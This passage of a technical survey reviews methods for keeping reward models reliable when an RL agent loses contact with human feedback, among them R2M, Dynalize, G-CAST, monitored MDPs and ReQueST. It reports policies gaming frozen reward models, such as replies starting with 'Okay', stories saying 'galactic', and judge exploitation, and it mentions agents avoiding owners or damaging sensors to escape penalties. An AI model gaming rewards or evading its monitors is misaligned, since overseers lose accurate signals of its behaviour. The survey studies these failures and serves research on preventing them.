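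If 10% of the problems have known answers, there are nine ordinary problems for each of these, so honest solutions would easily come out ahead. At 1%, there are 99, and the trick would have a slight advantage. This roughly fits the reported results, but nobody has tested whether it explains them.

Known answers take little space to store, so this remedy suits an agent that is about to lose contact with humans. But it only works on tasks whose answers a judge can check against a reference. On a long run, the agent would have to reuse the stored problems, and it might memorise their answers while still using tricks on other problems.

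People also influence this method through their choice of question. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model the correct answer during training and a random answer in testing. Models trained on thousands of true correctness labels, or on the question "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer they were given. Another model was trained on whether the solution followed logically from the problem, even if its answer was wrong. It mostly ignored the random answer and got more than 80% of the problems right.

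### Retraining a judge on its own verdicts

If known answers are scarce, perhaps a machine can update the reward model in place of people. How much this helps should depend on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers. If these errors are random, the judge will reject most of them on a second look, and retraining it on several of its own verdicts on each answer will make it more accurate. If it always accepts the same 30%, such as every answer that sounds confident, retraining reinforces the mistake. Correcting a consistent error requires information that isn't in the judge's verdicts.

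The systems below all change the reward during training, using sources that range from the policy's internal state to labelled cases from a working business.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R2M that uses no new labels. The reward model receives the policy's answer and also its hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally while producing the answer. The researchers first found that hidden states were more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels, so they seem to contain some information about quality.

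After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. It then uses these pairs to retrain a small part of the reward model, namely the layers that process the hidden states and the layer that outputs the score.

The table gives win rates against reference answers for a policy that wrote summaries and for an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model's win rates are adjusted for length.

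| Reward during training | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 42.3% | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 75.3% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own scores | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| R2M without retraining | 50.6% | 24.4% |
| R2M | 81.6% | 34.5% |

Retraining the reward model on its own scores alone made the summaries worse than leaving it frozen, and helped only a little in chat. Retraining improved both when the hidden states were added. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%, so the states contributed to the improvement in chat.

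The reward model's accuracy on a test set of labelled comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with one policy and to 78.6% with another. But these comparisons are not between answers that the optimised policies wrote, which are where overoptimisation occurs. With Meta's chat characters, accuracy on one batch of labels quickly stopped predicting accuracy on the next.

R2M's labelling method is a concern for longer runs. If the policy finds an answer that the reward model badly overrates, that answer will probably have the highest score in its group. R2M then labels it as preferred, and retraining raises its score further. A second term in the training objective widens the gaps between scores, which would add to the effect. Human refresh instead lowers the scores of overrated answers.

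Huang and colleagues prove a two-term upper bound on the reward model's misalignment. Using the hidden states shrinks one term but doesn't change the other, which appears to represent how far the policy's behaviour has shifted. So even in theory, the method offers no clear protection against a shift that grows for as long as the agent trains.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

An agent that chooses its own tasks can also exploit a judge through that choice. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to write factual questions, answer them with a tool that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and judge the answers. Training cycled through these three roles, which shared the same parameters.

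The question writer earned more reward when the judge's verdicts on the policy's answers were divided. The measure was entropy, which for a pass rate *p* is

entropy = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The value is zero if every answer passes or every answer fails, and is highest, at 0.69, when half pass. This was meant to reward questions at the edge of the policy's ability.

In one experiment the researchers left out the judge's training. Accuracy improved for two cycles, but in the third, the question writer began producing questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's verdicts on these were close to random, so about half the answers passed and the question writer earned nearly the maximum reward. The policy could learn nothing from these questions and stopped improving.

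Training the judge reduced this problem a good deal. The judge earned reward for matching verdicts that the same model had given earlier on the policy's answers. Its accuracy rose from cycle to cycle on a separate test of real questions with correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Some of that gain probably came from information outside the model. A judge that searches Wikipedia can find out that an answer is wrong, whereas Rentschler and Roberts's judges saw only the solution.

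The policy eventually overtook one trained on real questions and answers with an earlier method, Search-R1. The Search-R1 policy had peaked early and then declined. The self-trained policy's progress also levelled off after several cycles. In the third cycle, the researchers tried adding real verification data equal to 1% of Search-R1's training set. Each item paired a real question with either its correct answer or a wrong one that another language model had written. The policy's accuracy then rose above what it had reached with self-generated data alone.

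The judge's own verdicts delayed the failure, and a small amount of ground truth raised the limit. Sun and colleagues recommend starting with the verdicts and adding the ground truth late. An agent out of contact would have to carry the ground truth from the start and save it until then. The search tool would be less of a problem because the agent can carry a copy of Wikipedia, although the copy would gradually go out of date.

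### Penalties that a language model writes

Counselling and fiction, unlike factual questions, have no answers to look up, so a reward model for them has to rely on human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept such reward models frozen and had a second language model look for exploits while the policy trained, a method they call Dynalize.

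Every five training steps, the second model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing, and it can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the reward:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A response that scores 1.5 but incurs two penalties ends up with 0.5, which is lower than a plainer response that scores 1.0 and incurs none. Penalties stay on the list until the sampled responses no longer trigger them.

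The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task. They measured the results with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for stories (scored from 0 to 100). "End" in the table is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| | Counselling: peak | Counselling: end | Stories: peak | Stories: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
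| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. With Dynalize, the benchmark scores peaked higher and fell much less. They still dropped slightly from their peaks, to 3.80 and 60.5 at the last step, so 200 steps may be too few to tell whether the method prevents overoptimisation or only slows it.

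The exploits were often trivial. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum where the story prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

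One "Okay" does no harm, so a judge who sees a single reply has little reason to object. The problem appears only across many replies, which may be why reward models trained on individual comparisons miss it. A program that regularly reads a batch of replies is better placed to catch it, without a person's help.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the discovered exploits to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with a response that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy still exploited it, mostly with different tricks. They retrained only once, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from repeating the process. Wolf and colleagues saw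 the benefit of refresh build up over several rounds.

The evaluation may be biased because the model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks. The researchers had two other language models score the same counselling conversations, and the gain was at least as large with both. A second concern, which is harder to dismiss, is that the largest improvement was on the part of MindEval that marks down formulaic and repetitive replies, which is close to what the penalties target. Human judges could settle whether the replies are better in other ways too.

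Human judgement enters Dynalize mainly through the reward model, which for counselling was trained on preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The penalties are based on what a language model has learned about good writing in general, guided by instructions that people wrote. They could continue during a gap in human feedback. But the language model that applies them is frozen and judges the policy by reading its text, as in the experiments of Rentschler and Roberts, so a long enough run might teach the policy to keep a bad habit in a form that the judge fails to recognise.

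### Pausing to repair the reward

A reward can also go out of date because the agent's job changes. In *G-CAST*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that helps businesses find suppliers on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. Over four periods, the number of tools the agent could use grew from 4 to 23, with new rules for using them. Their system, also called G-CAST, keeps retraining the agent on customers' daily requests.

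The system's reward is a set of explicit rules instead of a network fitted to preferences. At first, the rules covered only format and procedure, such as whether the agent made valid tool calls and gave a final answer, so a neatly formatted answer with an invented price could have earned full reward. After audits found unsupported claims in answers, the developers added a penalty for them. Later versions added rules for choosing and following the right procedure.

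The agent attempts each request eight times. G-CAST compares the rewards with a reference level, which is the average reward in that round after removing the top and bottom 5%, and decides how to use the request:

- If all eight attempts fall below the reference, the agent learns to imitate a verified answer, provided one exists.
- If some are above and some below, the request goes to reinforcement learning.
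- If all eight are above, the request serves as a check that later versions still handle it.

Verified answers matter most for the requests that the agent always fails, because eight failures give reinforcement learning nothing worth strengthening.

Before training, the system runs a reliability check for signs that the reward is wrong, such as high scores for attempts that deserve low ones. If it finds any, it pauses training, collects cases of the suspected error with reference labels, and proposes a change to the scoring rules. The new rules must score those cases correctly without changing earlier correct judgements, and then pass a trial training run. A retrained agent replaces the current one only if it does well on both new and old kinds of request.

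Yu and colleagues report that G-CAST adapted to new demand better than AutoTrainess, an automated training system, and preserved more of the agent's earlier abilities. They scored all versions with the final set of reward rules, which makes the comparison fair. But training used the same scoring terms from the third period on, so an agent that had learned to exploit those rules would also do well in the evaluation. A measure such as completed purchases would be stronger evidence.

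### What would keep running without a link

None of these systems was built for an agent cut off from human feedback, but their designs suggest which parts would keep working without it.

| System | Could continue | Would run out or go stale |
|---|---|---|
| R2M | Retraining on its own scores | The human preferences in the original reward model |
| Agentic self-learning | Question writing, searching and judging | Real verification data and the copy of Wikipedia |
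| Dynalize | Finding and penalising repeated habits | The human preferences in the original reward model |
| G-CAST | Checking the reward and pausing | Verified answers and reference labels for new kinds of request |

R2M could run indefinitely, but nothing in its design would stop it if the scores became wrong. G-CAST can pause training, but without new reference labels it might stay paused until contact returned. Staying paused is probably the better fault for an agent with permanent effects on its surroundings. The last accepted policy could still serve requests during the pause, though.

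## Agents whose supervisor stops giving rewards

The self-training systems replace the missing human reward with another one. Another line of research keeps the original reward but assumes the agent can no longer see it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no negative reward, but the floor is still wet. The robot shouldn't treat the missing reward as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, nor should it learn to avoid its owner or damage the sensors to escape negative rewards.

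### The environment and the monitor

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives its reward after every action.

A monitored Markov decision process keeps all this, under the name of the environment, and adds a monitor that controls which rewards the agent sees. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For the household robot, the monitor's state could be whether the owner is home, a monitor action could be calling the owner over, and the monitor's reward could be a small penalty for each call. Each step goes as follows:

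1. The agent chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor.
2. The environment changes state and generates a reward.
3. The monitor either passes this reward on or returns a blank, written ⊥.
4. The monitor changes state too and gives the agent its own reward, which the agent always sees.

The agent's objective is the total of both kinds of reward, with later rewards counting for less. This total includes environment rewards the agent never saw, so a missing reward can't be assumed to be zero.

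Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a human supervisor who leaves. The agent then gets only blanks instead of rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In these terms, an agent is out of contact when its monitor is in a state that returns only blanks and no action can change that state.

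The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which returns either the real reward or a blank. A frozen reward model never returns a blank, even for unfamiliar behaviour, so the theory does not cover an agent that treats the model's outputs as observed rewards.

### A corridor with two coins

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the corridor has six cells and the agent starts in the second. A coin in the first cell is worth 1 and a coin in the sixth is worth 10. Taking either coin ends the run. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has switched on a monitor, which deducts 1 point. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

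The left coin is one move away and worth 1. The right coin is four moves away, so it is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The best policy is to walk right with the monitor off.

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically. They assign the highest possible value to anything untried and lower it when the observed rewards are smaller. Here, both coins start with an estimate of 10, so the left one is worth 10 and the right one 7.29 after discounting for the delay. The agent goes left and gets a blank, so its estimate for the left coin stays at 10 and it goes left on every later run too. It never switches on the monitor, because it expects to lose a point and gain nothing by doing so.

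An agent whose supervisor will stop giving rewards has to accept some loss to get information while the supervisor is still there to provide it. Once the agent has seen both coins, it can keep walking to the correct one forever without a supervisor.

### When a problem has no solution

Suppose contact ends when the agent has seen only the left coin, and rewards can be anywhere between −10 and 10. The right coin might be worth 10 or −10. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, but it should walk right in the first and stay away in the second. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes a problem as unsolvable if no policy is optimal under every reward function the agent cannot tell apart. The extreme case is a hopeless problem, in which any policy could be optimal, for example a task whose rewards the agent never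 sees.

A hidden reward doesn't matter if no value it could have would change the best action. For example, if no coin could be worth more than 1, the right-hand coin would be worth at most 0.73 after the delay, and going left would be best whatever its actual value. Kazemipour and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which a single permanently hidden reward makes a problem unsolvable. They expect permanently hidden rewards in practice, since supervisors may never be available in the evening and training may not cover every state.

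The goal for these problems is a minimax-optimal policy. The agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and then finds the best policy under that assumption. In the corridor, it treats the right coin as worth −10 and takes the left one. This earns 6.29 points less than taking the right coin if that coin was really worth 10, and 8.29 points more if it was worth −10.

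### Deciding that no answer will come

An agent can see that a reward is missing at each step, but it can't directly observe that the reward will never arrive. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that alternates between two kinds of run.

In runs meant to perform well, it adds a bonus to each estimated reward of

β / √N

where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has observed that reward. The bonus encourages the agent to try poorly known actions and shrinks as observations accumulate. For a reward that the agent has never observed, the algorithm uses the lowest possible value instead. Without this exception, N would stay at zero for hidden rewards, and the agent would go back to them for ever.

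Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to see. So in other runs, the agent tries only to observe rewards it has not yet seen. After an action's reward has gone unseen *n* times in a row, the algorithm puts an upper bound of 1 − exp(−β/*n*) on the chance of seeing it next time, where β is a separate constant. If β is 3, the bound is 26% after 10 unseen rewards and 3% after 100. In the experiments, the number of these runs grew with the logarithm of the total number of runs. With natural logarithms, that would be about 14 runs in a million, so an agent whose supervisor had left would spend little time on them.

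Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. The algorithm learned to take the shortest route to the treasure that avoided the snake and those cells. An earlier algorithm kept visiting the cells because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and were never corrected. The new algorithm still succeeded when the monitor revealed observable rewards only 5% of the time, though more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance.

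This test favors a pessimistic agent because the hidden cells were as bad as possible. The same agent would have avoided them just as strongly if they had contained high rewards.

The method can also fail when the agent permanently loses contact with its supervisor. Once the agent has observed a reward, the algorithm no longer treats that reward pessimistically, and if observations then stop, the bonus stops changing. Suppose β is 1. An action seen once with a reward of 0.2 gets a bonus of 1 and scores 1.2, while an action seen 100 times with an average reward of 1 gets a bonus of 0.1 and scores 1.1. The agent would choose the worse action every time because no new observation would correct its score. Designers could avoid this by removing the bonuses when contact ends.

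### Watering plants without being watched

Strict pessimism treats each hidden reward separately, even when the situation is similar to a familiar one, whereas a neural network can generalise. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry or partly dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. Plants dry out at random, and each run lasts 100 steps.

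In one version, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, for 0.2 points. The researchers compared three ways of handling blanks:

- A robot with a reward model, fitted to the rewards it had seen and used for every update, learned to water well and soon stopped asking.
- A robot that counted blanks as zero went on asking all the time.
- A robot that discarded every step with a blank asked only when it watered a plant.

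Counting missing rewards as zero would be especially harmful after a supervisor left, because the robot would gradually unlearn its job. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, 22 missing rewards would reduce the estimated reward for watering a dry plant from 1 to below 0.1. A robot that discards missing rewards would stop learning but keep its existing estimates.

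In another version, the robot always saw its rewards in the left half of the room and never in the right. This problem is formally unsolvable because the robot can't observe whether watering plants on the right is wrong. The minimax-optimal policy would assign −1 to every step on the right, even walking, and so would keep the robot out of that half.

The robot with a reward model watered both halves almost equally well over ten training runs, and its policy was close to optimal. The reward model had learned only from the left half, but plants on the right looked the same. Its inputs also didn't include whether the monitor was on, so it could not directly predict different rewards for unwatched behaviour. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small remaining difference to the walls, which make some views differ between the two sides.

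The result is consistent with the theory. The formal definition allows any reward in an unobserved state, but the network works as if similar-looking situations have similar rewards, which was true in this room.

### Cacti

The researchers then made the assumption false by putting four ordinary plants in the watched half, and four plants and four cacti in the unwatched half. Watering a cactus carried a 1-point penalty, but the robot never saw it. Because of extrapolation error, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation, meaning that the agent wrongly extends rewards from observed to unobserved states.

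In a third room, the watched half contained both plants and cacti, so the robot could learn to treat them differently. The unwatched half also had four plants of an unfamiliar kind. The robot received what was in the room as codes of three binary digits: 1,1,0 for ordinary plants, 0,1,1 for cacti and 0,0,0 for bare floor. The unfamiliar plants had one of the five remaining codes.

A simplified reward model shows why their scores are uncertain. Suppose it scores an object by adding *a*, *b* and *c* for a 1 in the first, second and third positions of its code. To fit the observed rewards for plants and cacti, it needs *a* + *b* = 1 and *b* + *c* = −1. Any value of *b* fits those rewards if *a* = 1 − *b* and *c* = −1 − *b*. A new plant with the code 1,0,0 then scores *a*, which is 1 if *b* is 0 and −0.5 if *b* is 1.5.

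### Planning for the worst few models

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained an ensemble of 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws *N* of these models, finds the *k* under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average result under those *k*. The 10-of-10 setting therefore averages over all ten models drawn, while 1-of-10 uses only the one under which the policy does worst.

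As an illustration, suppose ten models predict these rewards for watering a new plant:

1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, −1.5

The ten predictions average 0.51, so a 10-of-10 policy would water the plant. The lowest five average −0.1 and the lowest is −1.5, so 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies would not water it if doing nothing scores 0. For an ordinary plant, all ten predictions would be close to 1 and every policy would water it.

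The table gives the average number of waterings per run, over 30 repetitions.

| Plant | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, watched half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unwatched half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, code 1,0,0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, code 1,1,1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, code 0,1,0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

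No policy watered the new plants with codes 0,0,1 and 1,0,1. With a single reward model, the robot watered the 1,0,0 plant about as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the opposite of a cactus's. How often the robot watered it varied widely between repetitions, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

Most of the improvement came from using many models rather than from pessimism. Averaging over the models (the 10-of-10 policy) cut watering of the 1,0,0 plant from 4.01 to 1.23, and planning for the worst model (the 1-of-10 policy) cut it only a little further, to 0.75. The 1-of-10 policy also watered ordinary plants about 12% less than the 10-of-10 policy. Both did better on ordinary plants than the policy with a single reward model, but that policy came from a different learning algorithm, so the comparison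 is weak evidence about the effect of caution.

There is another possible cost that the counts don't reveal. If the new plants needed water, the cautious robot left them dry.

The ensemble took 83.3 GPU-hours to train, at about ten minutes per model, while the agents in the other rooms took three hours each. Finding a cautious policy afterwards took less than 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an agent could store the trained ensemble and replan with little compute while out of contact.

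The researchers report no cautious policy for the room with unfamiliar cacti. That would have been a harder test, because all 500 models might have made the same error.

None of these robots was fully cut off from rewards, which kept arriving in the watched half of the room or on request. The rewards were also exact numbers instead of human preferences, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling state in the 2026 version of their paper that they assume the observed rewards are truthful. Even so, results got worse after about 6 million training steps in the room where the robot could ask for rewards, and after 5 to 7 million in the half-watched room. The researchers suspect plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn as training goes on. In the half-watched room, rewards fell in both the watched and unwatched halves, so missing rewards can't fully explain the decline.

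### Stopping, or keeping to what is familiar

When an agent is uncertain and has no supervisor to ask for help, it can stop, keep to familiar situations, or switch to a simpler policy that people tested beforehand.

Stopping is an action like any other, and the environment still generates rewards after the agent stops. In the plant room, a correct watering earns 1 point and overwatering loses 1. About five drying events occur in 100 steps, so a robot that stops once all the plants are wet gives up as many as five points over that time. Ignoring floor spills, the robot should stop only if more than half of its waterings would be mistakes. The reason to continue is stronger with real plants, because a dead plant doesn't recover when the supervisor returns.

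The Curiosity rover can stop driving during a solar conjunction because it is usually safe when parked. Stopping is harmful if something deteriorates without the agent's work, such as plants that need watering or a patient who depends on an infusion pump. It is also harmful if the agent has to keep acting to protect itself or others, as a drone in flight does. A robot that stops halfway through a task may leave a valve open or a pan on the heat. It would be better for people to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and for the agent to go there before stopping.

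How much an agent loses by waiting also depends on how long the gap lasts. A robot that waits two days for advice may lose very little, but if contact has ended for good, waiting means abandoning the task.

A pessimistic agent won't necessarily stop in an unfamiliar state. It has never seen the reward for standing still there, so a minimax policy scores standing still as low as every other action. The policy can only return to familiar states as quickly as possible, which is impossible if the agent is a robot and damage has made every state unfamiliar.

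Staying in familiar states works better as long as the agent can still reach some. In the plant room, the cautious policies kept watering ordinary plants and mostly left new ones alone. But the agent has to recognise what is unfamiliar, which the robot that watered cacti failed to do. A familiar state can also become dangerous after the last human judgement. For example, a plant that was healthy in spring may need different care in autumn, but the reward model won't reflect this because it no longer receives feedback.

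### Switching to a tested policy

*Position* advises developers to keep fallback policies that they can activate if a learning agent behaves unexpectedly. An agent that is out of contact has to switch to a fallback policy automatically. A large KL divergence or growing disagreement among reward models could trigger the switch.

A tested policy is safe only in the conditions in which people tested it. Orsula and colleagues simulated damaged machines that failed unless they adapted, so falling back on an old policy would not have helped these machines.

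Some policies also need rewards to run, even after they stop learning. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* gives an example that could describe an agent sharing goods between two people. The result is the smaller of their two totals. One person, chosen at random, receives 4 units, and the agent then chooses who receives the next 4. If the agent sees the first reward, it gives the next 4 to the other person, and the result is always 4.

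Now suppose the agent can't see the first reward and uses a reward model instead. The model predicts the average, 2 units each, which doesn't reveal who received the goods. The agent chooses the wrong person half the time and leaves the other with nothing, so the average result is 2. A different first action always gives each person 3 units. The agent should have taken that route, but it learned its policy while it could see the true rewards, when the first route was better. The paper concludes that an agent that will have only a reward model after deployment should train with that model's outputs. The same advice seems sensible for any fallback policy that needs a reward signal.

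### The case for continual learning

*Position* argues against fixed policies in what it calls measurable deployment, where an agent can't represent or find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. It argues that the best agents in this setting never stop learning, though it accepts that a program that has solved checkers has nothing more to learn.

The paper lists four reasons why a deployed agent's situation keeps changing: the agent's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings change by themselves, people change their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. In a simulated example, friction builds up in a pendulum's joint. A fixed policy eventually fails, but an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

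Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Learning from users' responses led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with riders learn from the outcomes of its matches, which brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

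In both cases, the service produces the reward signal as part of its normal operation. An agent out of contact has no such signal, and *Position* limits its claim to deployments where a signal exists and can be trusted. It gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is evaluated with extensive instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. It also notes that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt what an agent learns.

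A frozen reward model satisfies the premise only superficially, because the rewards it keeps producing contain no new information about what people want. If the owner of the plant robot decides to let one plant die, the reward model will keep rewarding the robot for watering it.

Other kinds of change are easier to follow without a supervisor. A robot can tell that its joint has become stiffer because the same force now moves the arm less. The agents that Orsula and colleagues studied adapted to damage for a while without receiving any rewards, so *Position* slightly overstates the problem when it says that there is nothing to learn from when reward is entirely absent. An agent out of contact has good reason to keep learning how its surroundings work, but much less reason to keep changing its estimate of what is worth doing. These two kinds of learning are hard to separate, though, if the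 reward predictor takes its inputs from the world model, as it did in Orsula and colleagues' simulations.

On safety, *Position* replies that fixed policies aren't a safe alternative because they either degrade or require human intervention. An agent out of contact can't get that intervention, so the choice is between a policy that slowly becomes outdated and a learner that nobody checks. The fixed policy will probably lose very little performance during a two-week blackout at a quiet site, but it may fail altogether over a year as a joint wears, and some learning would then be worth the risk. Lyft's engineers tested their system extensively before its global release by alternating between policies and comparing the results. An agent that has lost its reward signal can't run that test on itself, so people would have to test how it learns without supervision before they deploy it.

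## Preparing a reward model before contact ends

In ordinary training, people correct the reward model after the agent has exploited it or reached an unfamiliar situation. Before contact ends, they can label some of these situations before the agent encounters them, if a person or program can think of or generate them. The ReQueST method produces them with a simulator learned from data. Inverse reward design assumes that people will miss some situations, and estimates which parts of the reward the agent has no reason to rely on.

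### Labels for behaviour that never happened

ReQueST is short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed it at Berkeley and DeepMind for agents that can't safely learn by making mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record behaviour in the environment, without rewards. The recordings can come from random actions or from a person who knows how to stay safe.
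2. They fit two models to the recordings. A generative model produces plausible starting states, and a dynamics model predicts what each action leads to.
3. An optimiser uses these models to synthesise short hypothetical behaviours.
4. A person labels each step of them as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels so far, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the person is satisfied with it.
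6. Only then does an agent act in the real environment. It plans with the dynamics model and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers, and each label has a fixed reward. In one task, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the ensemble assigns a state a 90% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe, the state's reward is 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1, so the agent prefers a neutral state.

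The optimiser looks for the hypothetical behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how plausible the behaviour is under the learned models, λ sets how much plausibility matters, and J is one of four criteria. The right-hand column describes the clips that each criterion produced in a car-racing game.

| J favours | What it guards against | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model overrates | Drove along the road and took a bend |
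| Low predicted reward | Too few examples of unsafe states | Left the road as fast as possible |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Guesswork in doubtful cases | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Novelty | Gaps that the ensemble's disagreement fails to reveal, especially early on | Stood still |

The high-reward criterion matters most for overoptimisation because it involves the same kind of search that the agent will later run, but with a person there to reject the results. In a navigation task, the earliest labels came from demonstrations in which a robot started in the lower left corner and found its goal a little way up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that going further up and right was even better. The first high-reward hypotheticals therefore landed in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared before any agent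 could act on it.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, the navigation task and the car-racing game. A program with access to the true reward gave the feedback instead of a person. One baseline followed the 2017 method of labelling the current agent's behaviour in the training environment, and another labelled random behaviour there.

The navigation task also had a trap in the upper right corner. The robot started far from it in training and right beside it in the test, which made this a kind of relearning test. The baselines never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one, though it didn't always reach the goal. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), published with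 the work, includes a chart showing a success rate of roughly 60% to 80% for ReQueST and zero for the baselines. In car racing, it also reports a peak reward near 1,700 for ReQueST and less than 1,000 for the baselines.

ReQueST's advantage depended on conditions changing after training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. People preparing for a short gap in feedback in a familiar place might do better to spend their time labelling ordinary behaviour.

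The criterion that mattered also varied by task. Leaving out disagreement hurt performance on the digit and navigation tasks. In car racing, where unsafe states are rare unless one looks for them, performance suffered most from leaving out low predicted reward.

ReQueST can generate queries only about situations that its learned models can produce, and in two of the tests the models already covered the ones it needed. The digit classifier was trained on 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, but the generative model was trained on all ten digits. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand and let the optimiser place the robot anywhere on the map, including in the trap. They describe this as a sanity check, in which they expected hypotheticals restricted to feasible moves to fail. The results show that ReQueST can find a danger within the range of its models, but not that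 it can find one when the recordings contain no sign of it.

### People and apples in a 3D arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena in the first person and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena as safely as they could, which gave the dynamics model about 10 million frames. The reward model took only 10 hours, during which a contractor watched clips generated by the dynamics model and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips followed random actions. The next 200 were split evenly between high and low predicted reward. The agent then planned by imagining 128 random courses of action, picking the one with the highest predicted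 reward, and following it for 50 steps before planning again.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. With ReQueST, accidents during training were 3 to 20 times rarer, and all of them were mistakes by contractors. Removing the recordings of those mistakes and retraining made no significant difference to the agent's safety. The contractors had marked being near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away without any examples of falls.

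Some dangers have no such border. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation goes from safe to unsafe the moment the robot opens its grip. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises.

In a second version of the arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and the agent pushed the blocks apart instead of eating apples. ReQueST's agent took its reward from the model trained on the contractors' curves, which marked the blocks as something to avoid. It was the only agent that could do the task.

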